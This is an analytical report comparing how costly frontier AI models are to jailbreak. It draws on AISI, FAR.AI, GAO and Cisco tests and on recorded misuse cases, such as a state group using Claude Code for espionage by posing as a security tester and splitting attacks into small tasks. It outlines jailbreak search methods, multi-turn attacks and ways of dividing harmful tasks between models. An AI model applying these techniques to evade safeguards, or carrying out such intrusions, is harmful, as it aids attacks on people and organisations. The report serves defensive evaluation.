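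The model that resisted for five hours on biological misuse and 10 minutes on other requests provides better support for the conclusion. Its capability was the same in both tests, so capability cannot explain the gap, but the developer's extra work on biological safeguards can. AISI also observed that the largest improvements came after companies added new training methods and real-time monitoring, and put more effort into finding and fixing universal jailbreaks. This evidence is still indirect, since AISI does not compare robustness with what each company spent.

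If the conclusion is right, a company's next, more capable model will not automatically be more robust, and a lead over rivals requires deliberate and continued investment. In Davies's experience, attackers have developed more sophisticated methods each time defenders made progress, and he believes the field is "a long way from cracking it" when adversaries are determined. AISI values strong safeguards partly because they give governments and defenders time to prepare. The cost of building a model with any given ability has historically fallen quickly, so a dangerous ability that only a few well-guarded models have today will probably appear later in cheaper, less guarded ones. Strong protection of the leading models delays the point at which criminals can easily use that ability, and AISI calls this delay an "adaptation buffer".

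### Whether a jailbroken model still performs well

A model may solve a hard problem badly if a jailbreak also requires it to decode a disguised request and keep up an elaborate role. Researchers call this loss of performance the jailbreak tax. If it were large, it would provide some protection even after the safeguards failed, because the attacker would be using a weaker model.

In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) measured how much capability models lose when jailbroken. They collected 28 jailbreaks from outside testers who had reported them to the company, from British and American government red teams, and from published research. Nineteen disguise the text with a code, and the other nine use methods such as role-play. The team tested them on five Claude models, from the small Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6, using five sets of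 multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology, as a stand-in for harmful biological work. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking the questions and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would.

Zhu and colleagues report the loss as a share of the model's normal score, so a fall from 60% correct to 40% would be a loss of one third. Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% on average, while Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when set to reason at greatest length before answering. With that setting, a jailbroken Opus 4.6 scored higher on all five tests than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. The main reason seems to be that stronger models are better at decoding. When the researchers examined the answers of three of the models, they found that Opus 4.5 could read several codes that Haiku 4.5 could not.

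The loss was greater on questions that require more reasoning. Across all the models, it averaged 21.8% on the test that relied most on reasoning and 12.0% on the one that relied least on it. In a preliminary experiment, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training worked on a longer task with many steps, and a selection of the jailbreaks reduced its performance by 40% on average. This might suggest that jailbreaks are less useful for long cyberattacks than for biology questions.

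But an attacker will use the best jailbreak they can find, not an average one. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of GPU time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, and tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that can take hundreds of steps. With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced its ability. AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 also appeared to preserve its performance on public tests of offensive cybersecurity. The safeguards did limit the automated attack. With blocking turned on, its success rate was 10.0% at first and 0% after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards against it.

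A jailbreak that leaves the model's abilities intact is also of little use if a classifier stops it. Zhu and colleagues tested this with 25 harmful biology requests on the three models that Anthropic protects with its classifiers. Most of the 28 jailbreaks almost never got past the latest classifier. Some complicated codes evaded it between 52% and 92% of the time, but they reduced the model's performance by about a third. An automated attack that AISI introduced in February 2026, which generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, evaded the classifier at least 92% of the time and reduced each model's performance by less than 5%.

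Multiple-choice scores don't measure how far a novice would get in a laboratory, but they show that a successful jailbreak can leave a model's knowledge nearly intact. Zhu and colleagues therefore advise developers who argue that a model is safe to release not to rely on jailbreaks making it less capable. The advice deserves weight because it rules out an argument their own employer could have used.

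## The same tests run on rival models

To help buyers compare models, testers have to name the models and attack each one in the same way. FAR.AI did both for its AI Security Leaderboard in July 2026, testing Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. It found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

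### How FAR.AI searched for jailbreaks

Timm and colleagues, who ran the tests, built each attack by combining techniques from published research, code repositories and online forums with a few of their own. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500. The random set represents an attacker who has a good collection of techniques but doesn't know which work best. Comparing it with the hand-picked set shows how much experience helps.

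The team wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of the five fields. Half are for specific technical information with little legitimate use, so leaving out the motive would not make them harmless. The other half state a harmful purpose. A combination that worked on only one kind of request could score at most 50% in a field, below the 75% that the team required of a universal jailbreak.

Running every combination on every request against four models would have taken more than two million exchanges, so the team worked in rounds. It tried each combination on eight requests per field and dropped it from any field where it failed on more than half. It then tried the remaining combinations on 24 new requests, again with a pass mark of 50%, and ran those that passed on all 72. To count as a universal jailbreak, a combination had to work on at least 54 of the 72 requests in one field.

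Three automated graders, all based on a small OpenAI model, scored each answer. One assessed whether the answer gave usable help, a second whether it addressed the request, and a third how much of the expected harmful content it contained. An answer counted as a success only if it passed all three. No grader checked whether the information was correct.

### What a jailbreak costs

Of the 1,000 random combinations, 63 were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Timm and colleagues spent an average of about $58 per jailbreak found for Grok and $278 for Gemini, which implies that the whole random search cost only about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini.

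According to the technical report, a jailbreak counted if it worked in a single field, and the random search found none that worked for biology on either model. This contradicts FAR.AI's launch article, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which describes $58 as the price of an attack that worked in every field.

A real attacker needs only one jailbreak but wants to be sure it works reliably. Timm and colleagues therefore separately estimated the cost for an attacker who tries the combinations in random order. The attacker tests each one on eight requests, drops it if fewer than half succeed, and tests the survivors on about 100 requests. The search ends with the first combination that reaches a 75% success rate. The expected cost is roughly the price of a query times the number of combinations tried times the average number of queries per combination. The estimate rises if the successful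 combinations resemble one another, because ten variants of one idea give fewer separate chances than ten different ideas.

The quick check on eight requests saves the attacker a lot of money. Suppose that one combination in 50 works, one in ten passes the quick check, and each query costs 10 cents. Every combination needs 8 queries and one in ten needs another 95, so the average is 17.5 queries per combination. The expected cost of finding a combination that works is 50 × 17.5 × $0.10, or about $88. Without the quick check, every combination would need 103 queries, and the expected cost would be $515.

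For an attacker who uses the quick check, Timm and colleagues estimated these costs of finding one universal jailbreak:

| Field | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol (each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | more than $14,200 |
| Biological | more than $14,200 | more than $14,200 | more than $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | more than $14,200 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | more than $14,200 |
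| Cyber | $206 | $581 | more than $14,200 |

The $14,200 figure is a lower bound for cases in which the random search found nothing. If 0.3% of all possible combinations were universal jailbreaks, a random sample of 1,000 would miss them all only about 5% of the time (0.997^1000). FAR.AI can therefore be 95% confident that the true share is below 0.3%, so an attacker would have to try more than 330 combinations on average to find one. A longer search without success would have raised the bound, so the identical figures for biology do not show that the four models are equally robust there.

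FAR.AI's claim of a more than hundredfold gap also depends on the measure. Comparing the $58 average with the $14,200 bound gives a ratio of about 245. The estimates in the table, which all come from one method, give ratios of 139 for Grok in the chemical field and 69 in cyber, and between 24 and 46 for Gemini. An attacker who skipped the quick check would spend between $719 and $954 to jailbreak Grok in any field except biology, and $6,200, nearly half the bound, to get past Gemini's cyber safeguards. These ratios are all minimums, because the true cost for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol may be far higher than $14,200. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but the order of the models stayed the same when Timm and colleagues varied the thresholds and other settings.

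The red-teamer's experience made the weaker models much easier to jailbreak. Of the 500 combinations the red-teamer chose, 385 (77%) were universal jailbreaks for Grok and 231 (46%) for Gemini, compared with 6.3% and 1.8% of the random ones. None worked on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The hand-picked attacks did best in the same fields as the random ones, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across the two weaker models. Experience seems to have helped the red-teamer exploit the same weak points more efficiently, rather than find different ones.

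The gap also existed in the previous generation of models. FAR.AI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found no universal jailbreak for either. The hand-picked set contained ten universal jailbreaks for biology on SpaceXAI's Grok 4.3 and none on its successor, Grok 4.5, but in the other four fields Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more. This supports AISI's view that robustness comes from deliberate work on particular weaknesses, not automatically with a new model.

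### What the prices leave out

All of FAR.AI's attacks used messages prepared in advance. Timm and colleagues excluded methods that use a model's responses to improve the next attempt, which cost more to run but work better against strong safeguards. Gleave, FAR.AI's head, is explicit that this is not the hardest possible test, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*

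The exclusion matters most for the models that did well. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, but AISI's experts had found one for its cyber safeguards in six hours. At $200 an hour, that would be $1,200 of labour. The results are not strictly comparable, because OpenAI changed the safeguards between the two sets of tests and AISI's experts may have had inside information. Even so, it is clear that a skilled attacker might need to spend less than $14,200 on a model of this kind.

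Other attackers may have to spend more than these prices, which cover only the queries sent to the model. The prices leave out the attacker's time and the cost of building a toolkit like FAR.AI's and replacing any accounts the developer bans. Timm and colleagues therefore present the figures as a comparison of how hard the models are to jailbreak, not as the absolute price for an attacker without their tools.

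The automated grading is another source of error. Members of the team labelled 600 answers by hand and found that the graders had wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attempts as successes, but had missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks, and a third of those in biology. If the graders missed a third of the successes for every technique, even one that worked on every biology request would score only 67%, below the threshold for a universal jailbreak. The miss rate must have varied between techniques, because the team found universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3. But the lack of any for Grok 4.5 is still weaker evidence of good biological safeguards than it seems.

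However, grading errors are unlikely to explain the gap between the models. The graders missed similar shares of the real jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro (24.7%) and Grok 4.3 (23.0%). Reviewers found no jailbreaks among the 200 answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in the hand-labelled sample. The team therefore could not measure the graders' miss rate for these two models, but it found no sign that many jailbreaks had gone undetected.

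The security company F5, which tests models with its own set of attacks, produced a ranking that matches FAR.AI's at both ends. F5's *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (August 2026) placed Fable 5 at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. This agreement makes it less likely that FAR.AI's choice of techniques happened to favour one developer.

### A minimum standard for safeguards

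FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards alongside the results. Version 1.0 lists common attack techniques and ways of combining them. To meet the standard, a model's safeguards must prevent any known or easily found combination from reliably producing usable help with cyberattacks or with weapons in the other four fields. The standard leaves the design of the safeguards to the developer.

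Timm and colleagues do recommend some ways to meet it. Filters should check the whole conversation, because a user can spread a harmful purpose over several messages. Developers should also monitor the reasoning a model writes before it answers. If a user asks for the answer in code, an output filter may not recognise it, but the reasoning may show what the model is about to provide. They also recommend classifiers that check the model's activations, and training the model to put the developer's instructions above the user's.

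Failing the standard is more informative than passing it. A model that fails is vulnerable to common attacks that competing models already resist, so its developer cannot blame an unsolved scientific problem. Passing shows only that a model resisted the kinds of attack FAR.AI tested. It may also become less informative over time, because a developer can generate thousands of similar combinations and train its safeguards on them. Timm and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since weaknesses that are easy to find should also be easy to repair. But a developer could repair them all and still be vulnerable to new techniques, so FAR.AI plans to revise the standard as attacks change.

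Using these methods well takes time, even if they are public. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of repeated testing and improvement. Anthropic had been using its classifiers since May 2025, and OpenAI had been using layered safeguards since July 2025. A developer that starts now can learn from their published work, but it still has to find and fix the weaknesses in its own system.

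### A covert test by US government auditors

Investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits and investigates for Congress, posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November 2026, their requests triggered safeguards on all four platforms, such as refusals, deleted information and suspended accounts. The investigators got past the safeguards with common techniques, and within 12 hours each platform had produced information that could help someone plan and carry out an attack.

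MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reported that GAO chose the platforms by popularity and assigned them to scenarios at random. GAO tested two platforms with a scenario about a bombing meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two with one about an attack on the electricity grid. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reported that the developers did not know about the tests. In this respect GAO's investigators were more like real attackers than AISI's experts, who work with the developers' cooperation.

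GAO checked the results through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and judged the plans largely viable. Some responses, however, contained inaccurate maps or overlooked physical barriers, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). The investigators assembled the plans themselves, using outside sources and their own experience as well as the platforms' answers. OpenAI objected that GAO had not consistently separated what ChatGPT contributed from what the investigators added. The objection is serious if the question is how far a person without the investigators' experience would have got.

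The test also did not measure uplift. GAO acknowledges that the information was not new and says the main benefit was speed, with plans taking hours instead of weeks or months. Anthropic questioned whether the platforms had any advantage over an ordinary internet search. According to IBTimes UK, GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said it was outside the scope of the investigation. Because no second group of investigators did the same task by ordinary search, the claimed time saving is an informed estimate, and the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence that the safeguards failed.

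Buyers cannot use the results to compare suppliers. GAO labels the platforms A to D and does not reveal which one gave which answers. Publishing the names would not have helped much, because GAO tested each platform only once, on one scenario. In a single test, a platform that fails half the time has a 50% chance of producing the same result as one that always fails. According to MeriTalk, GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance and that the results did not support comparisons.

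GAO left its prompts out of the public report so that others could not copy them. Anthropic asked in a letter for any further information that would help it reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*.

GAO's findings do not contradict FAR.AI's, because the two organisations tested different models and counted different things as success. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026), GAO tested Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash, which all predate Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. To count a success, GAO needed only enough information for one plan, while FAR.AI required a technique that worked on most requests in a field. A model could therefore fail GAO's test through a narrow jailbreak even if FAR.AI's search would find no universal one.

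All four companies told GAO that they had worked to strengthen their safeguards. As evidence, OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 of the responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra and found that the model generally refused more often or gave safer answers. IBTimes UK noted that GAO did not independently verify this result. The test also favors the newer model, because GAO's investigators had chosen those requests to get past an older one, and a real attacker who met a new refusal would try something else.

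The test also offers limited evidence about account monitoring. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories after the investigators had already seen the information, and GAO could not tell whether the removals were a safety measure or an error.

### Attackers who continue the conversation

GAO's investigators could respond to each refusal, while FAR.AI's attacks were fixed in advance. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) measured how much difference this makes for 15 closed models, which outsiders can use but not download. Both work for Cisco, a network equipment company that also sells AI security products. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts and ran a total of 6,986 attacks across all the models in longer conversations, where the attacker could rephrase a refused request, split it into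 steps or build up to it gradually.

Single prompts succeeded between 2.19% and 64.91% of the time, depending on the model, and attacks in longer conversations between 7.89% and 88.30%. No model resisted every attack. Against Gemini 3 Pro, the success rate rose from 18.10% for single prompts to 73.35% in longer conversations. Single prompts succeeded at similar rates against Claude Opus 4.5 (2.19%) and GPT-5.4 (2.74%), but in longer conversations the rates were 11.16% and 24.68%. A buyer who saw only the single-prompt results would have missed most of that difference.

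But the length of the conversation cannot be the whole explanation. Three of Amazon's Nova models resisted attacks better in the longer conversations, and for one of them, Nova Lite, the attack success rate fell by almost 35 percentage points. An attacker who can send several messages can always stop after one, so extra messages should not put the attacker at a disadvantage. The two sets of tests probably also differed in their requests or techniques. Conley and Chang rightly describe their analysis as comparative, not causal.

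A model's reasoning setting can affect its robustness as much as the choice of supplier. When Conley and Chang switched on the reasoning mode of Grok 4.1 Fast, which makes the model work through a problem before answering, the success rate of attacks in longer conversations fell by 44.83 percentage points. Timm and colleagues also report that models are generally harder to jailbreak at higher reasoning levels. A customer who chooses a faster or cheaper mode may therefore get a less robust model than a published score suggests. Reasoning levels do not explain FAR.AI's ranking, because Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran at a medium level in the first round of tests, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro ran at a high one.

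Cisco's figures are a poor guide to the risks that concern FAR.AI and GAO. Conley and Chang tested models without the content filters that a finished product may have, and their categories include much milder material. The categories where single prompts succeeded most often included hate speech, profanity and specialised advice. A model that swears when pressed may still refuse to help with a weapon. Cisco also benefits if customers conclude that a model's own safeguards are not enough, so its general warning should be treated with caution. But this interest gives Cisco no obvious reason to favour one developer's model over another's.

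All the tests so far involve a user who wants the model to assist harm. In prompt injection, the user is the victim, and the model has to recognise that a sentence planted in a web page or document is not a command. Cisco's "direct prompt injection" category belongs with jailbreaks, because the user types the manipulative instructions. A bank that lets a model read customers' emails may care more about planted instructions than about harmful requests from its own staff. Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker also shows wide gaps between models, but a buyer using it needs to check whether a score measures resistance to prompt injection or to harmful requests from users.

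### How every model can be breakable at very different prices

The claim that every model can be jailbroken means that some search will eventually succeed, while FAR.AI's prices reflect how long one particular kind of search takes. AISI's experts have succeeded against every system they attacked, but a cheap automated search can fail on the same systems. Both findings are compatible with a large difference in robustness, since one model can take much longer to jailbreak than another even if both can be jailbroken.

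The size of the difference depends on the attacker. For an unskilled attacker using FAR.AI's toolkit, jailbreaking Fable 5 in the cyber field costs at least 69 times as much as jailbreaking Grok 4.5. AISI's experts needed 30 minutes to jailbreak the easiest recent model and five hours for the hardest, about a tenfold gap. The two studies used different models and methods, so the comparison is rough, but skill plausibly narrows the gap. Experts, unlike unskilled attackers, can invent a new technique when the known ones fail.

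The difference between $300 and $14,200 matters little to a government agency that wants to misuse a model, but a person acting alone might be able to afford only the cheaper search. Strong safeguards therefore do most to stop attackers with little money or skill, unless those attackers can switch to a model with weaker safeguards.

A shared technique could also remove the gap quickly, because a universal jailbreak is very easy to copy. An unverified claim from July 2026 describes a jailbreak for all the leading models. If it is true, FAR.AI's prices have little relevance for anyone who has the technique. The claim has not been tested under controlled conditions, so it is not a good reason to set aside measured differences. It does show why a price of this kind needs a date and a description of the attacks it is based on.

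## Recorded misuse, and attackers' choice of model

These prices and hours come from testers who meant no harm. Developers also publish accounts of people they caught misusing their models, and a few describe what attackers did when a model refused.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to break into organisations' computer systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company labels GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

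The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and that it was helping to test defences. Their software also split each attack into small technical tasks for separate copies of Claude, and each task looked routine on its own. Researchers at the security company LayerX reported that Claude would still attack a network for users who claimed to be testing the network's defences, according to a New York Times article carried by The Indian Express in May 2026.

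Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to an attack. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings. The group relied mostly on standard open-source security tools, so Claude seems to have supplied labour and coordination more than new techniques. It also slowed the group down by reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results.

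Anthropic's monitoring eventually detected the sustained activity, which the other safeguards had missed, but only after some of the intrusions had succeeded. Over the next ten days, the company banned accounts as it identified them and informed victims and the authorities.

Outsiders can check little of this account. Anthropic named no victims and published no technical traces, such as server addresses, that other security teams could look for in their own records. Its estimate of Claude's share of the work comes from logs that only Anthropic holds. When the company published more cases in September 2026, The National (2026) quoted an X user who complained that Anthropic "says more stuff that cannot be verified". The complaint fits the 2025 report better than the later one, which lists domains and network addresses for some cases. Anthropic also has mixed motives, because misuse of Claude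 is embarrassing but a story in which Claude replaces a team of hackers advertises its abilities. The misuse itself is therefore easier to believe than Anthropic's estimate of how much of the work Claude did.

### Cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. According to Anthropic, GTG-1002's methods had spread to every type of attacker the company investigated, including people acting alone.

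One was a French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks in spring 2026. The activist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. The material stolen from one platform included about 140,000 records with users' political opinions. The activist also built a dark web service where anyone could search by name for people linked to the targeted political movement. Anthropic judges that a campaign like this would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. Anthropic had no comparison group, so this is an informed opinion, like GAO's estimate of time saved.

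The campaign ran for a month on stolen API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use Claude. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Stolen keys make account monitoring less effective because the harmful requests are mixed with a legitimate customer's. Bans also hinder an attacker less if they have other keys.

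Another group, in northern Yemen, used Claude Code in place of software engineers to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but it hid its purpose and spread the work over many sessions. It test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out what had gone wrong. Anthropic banned the accounts, but by then the group had built simulation tools that run without Claude.

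In one of the few cases with a figure for how often refusals worked, someone used free Claude accounts to develop surveillance software aimed at people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten of the openly malicious requests, but its safeguards worked less consistently when the user broke the project into smaller tasks. GTG-1002 exploited the same weakness with far greater resources.

Anthropic found no such misuse of Fable 5 or its Mythos models, except for one case in which an outside company collected a model's answers to train its own model. Stronger safeguards may partly explain this, but attackers also had much less opportunity to misuse these models, because Fable 5 was on sale for less than three months of the period and only approved organisations could use Mythos.

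### What the record leaves out

Developers can report only the misuse they notice, and they choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones it found. These cases prove that particular kinds of misuse happen, but they don't show how common such misuse is or how often safeguards prevent it.

The number of cases a developer reports is also a poor measure of how safe its model is. Suppose one developer has 100 harmful operations on its platform and catches and reports 60, while a rival has 300 and catches and reports 15. The first developer reports four times as many cases, so a buyer who counted published cases would wrongly choose the rival, which missed 285 operations compared with the first developer's 40.

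The attackers whom developers catch probably differ from those they miss. Anthropic notes that users who state a harmful purpose are often unsophisticated, because more careful ones make each request look legitimate. GTG-1002 drew attention through sustained activity that peaked at several operations per second. An attacker who needed only a few answers and spread out the requests would be much harder to detect.

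Developers have no record of how their models are misused once downloaded, though a hosted model's logs occasionally reveal some of this misuse. Anthropic found that a user in China had designed software for attacks on air defences and connected it to a model running on a private network. Anthropic could see this only because the user was also working with Claude. If an attacker switches entirely from Claude to a downloaded model, Anthropic's logs look the same as if the attacker had abandoned the plan. Nobody can therefore tell from the record how much harm refusals prevent.

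### When a refusal prevents harm

A refusal prevents harm only if the attacker has no adequate alternative. Critics of safeguards can argue that a determined attacker will use another model, so a careful developer loses customers without making anyone safer. A central question in the dispute over Fable 5 was whether other tools offered the same help.

Some users switch models when one refuses their requests. In May 2026, Anthropic investigated a platform that gave scientists access to Claude in countries where the company does not offer it. Many were virologists, and one project aimed to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm. The platform's developer had added a fallback that automatically sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the operator was back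 within days. The developer later wrote a test to check that biology requests Claude normally rejects went to a more permissive model instead.

In the second case, a researcher planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals spent several weeks working with Claude. Because classifiers blocked this kind of work on Anthropic's stronger models, the researcher used two of its weakest, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that the models' help was mostly clerical and substantially less than a more capable model would have given. However, Anthropic would not know if the researcher had also used a stronger model from another company.

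FAR.AI's prices show how much depends on the alternatives. They averaged about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, against more than $14,000 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who cares only about getting a task done will pay the lowest price among the models that can do it:

cost to the attacker = the minimum of the jailbreak prices of all capable models

If all four models can do the task, the attacker can choose Grok 4.5 and pay $58, however strong Fable 5's safeguards are. If SpaceXAI brought Grok 4.5 up to Fable 5's standard, the attacker would switch to Gemini, and the cost would rise only to $278. Google would also have to improve its safeguards before the cost exceeded $14,000.

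If only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol can do the task, an attacker must pay more than $14,000 until a less guarded model can do it too or someone finds a cheaper way past the safeguards of one of the two. Strong safeguards therefore prevent the most harm when they protect an ability that no poorly guarded model has. For older abilities, improving the safeguards on the least guarded model that can do the task does more good than further improving those on the best guarded one.

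The calculation leaves out the quality of the result. An attacker may pay more for a model that makes fewer mistakes, just as an honest customer would. The calculation also assumes that the attacker knows which model is easiest to jailbreak and that no capable open-weight model is available.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Jailbreaking an open-weight model can cost even less than $58. Removing its refusals used to take expertise, but Noam Schwartz, head of the AI security company Alice, told the New York Times that "now you can just do it from your phone", according to The Indian Express. Sometimes an attacker can get past the refusals without removing them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro occasionally refused a cyber task in the UK institute's tests, but complied after a few repeated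 attempts.

These models are also cheap to run. At advertised prices, one long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. AISI estimated that the same run would cost $46 with GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The cheaper models did not get as far, so these are prices per attempt, not per successful attack.

The substitution argument therefore depends heavily on how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that this lag had averaged four months since January, using an index that combines results from many tests of ability. The average gap on the index was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the lag had grown slightly since October 2025.

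The UK institute's estimate of the lag, four to seven months, covers only cybersecurity. The lower figure comes from 70 separate tasks, which range in difficulty from technically trained beginner to expert level. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on them as Opus 4.6, released in February. The higher figure comes from simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack. One of these attacks takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours for it. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

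AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap in cybersecurity seems to have narrowed. AISI considers the simulated networks weaker evidence than the separate tasks because it has fewer of them. The simulated networks also lack active defenders, which makes them easier to attack than well-protected real networks.

Other measurements give a similar range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an October 2026 estimate that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. The AI newsletter Interconnects notes that the gap on Epoch AI's general index has stayed at roughly three to seven months since the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model. The newsletter cautions that such indices test models in simple set-ups, without the specialised software that developers train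 them to use.

A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability when the leading models improve quickly. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will match the large advances that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. An attacker who needs those abilities might have to wait longer than four to seven months.

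The lag might also shrink if developers can copy abilities from closed models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic accuses Alibaba, which has released some of its Qwen models with open weights, of using fraudulent accounts to distill Claude through more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. Anthropic warns that a model trained this way can acquire Claude's abilities without its safeguards. The company has a commercial interest in stopping such copying, and it does not estimate how many months distillation saves a rival.

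### Dividing a task between models

An attacker can use more than one model. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt first described this problem in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024). If a harmful project has difficult parts that look harmless and easy parts that are plainly malicious, the attacker can give the difficult parts to a capable model with strong safeguards and the malicious parts to a weaker model that does not refuse them.

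The three researchers tested two ways of dividing the work. In one, a person identified the harmless parts. In the other, the weaker model wrote harmless tasks for the stronger one, then used the answers as examples when completing the original request. Together, the models produced vulnerable code, hacking scripts, explicit images and manipulative social media posts at much higher rates than either did alone. The stronger model never had to give a malicious answer, so a red team that tested it by itself could find nothing wrong.

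The virology platform's developer similarly used Claude to write much of the code that sent sensitive requests to other models, presenting the job as a fix for over-refusal. Claude also helped edit documents from the chikungunya project, which described the changes to the virus as a loss of function instead of a gain. A classifier built to recognise dangerous laboratory instructions has little to detect in either task.

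This makes the substitution argument stronger than the lag figures alone suggest. An open-weight model may be four to seven months behind and still be good enough for the malicious parts of a project, while a guarded model does the rest. But the method fails if the hardest part is recognisably harmful, because the guarded model will refuse it and the weaker model won't be able to do it. The 2024 experiments involved fairly mild harms, so they do not show how often an attack on a well-defended network, or work on a weapon, can be divided this way.

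### Why a refusal may still help

Even a temporary lead gives defenders time to prepare, which AISI calls an "adaptation buffer". If a closed model starts finding a new kind of software flaw in April and an open-weight model can do so in October, software companies have six months to find and fix such flaws. The delay helps much less if they don't use it, or if the threat is a pathogen for which nobody can develop a vaccine in six months.

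Defenders can also use open-weight models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, says the defensive benefit is overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. His point also limits the value of delay, since the slowest defenders may not be ready when the lead ends.

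Some attackers will give up before they find a weak model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes a race in which a person whose requests fail tries other models until they lose interest, attract the attention of security staff or find one that complies. Suppose that at each well-guarded model 40% of attackers give up and the developer catches another 10%. Half would then go on to the next model, and a quarter would remain after two. An attacker who already knows which model is weakest will start there and skip the well-guarded ones. Casual attackers probably begin with whatever model they already use. Public rankings such as FAR.AI's help buyers, but they also help attackers find the weakest model.

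More determined attackers have to choose between capability and secrecy. A hosted model may be more capable, but its developer keeps records, which attackers can avoid by downloading a model that is usually months behind. GTG-1002 had state backing and good reason to stay hidden, yet it used Claude, and Anthropic caught it. The group presumably thought Claude was enough better than the alternatives to justify the risk. This is some evidence that attackers can't always switch models without losing capability, though groups that chose secrecy would not appear in Anthropic's records. Attackers may also lose less by using a downloaded model now than they did in 2025, because open-weight models have moved closer to the leading models in cybersecurity.

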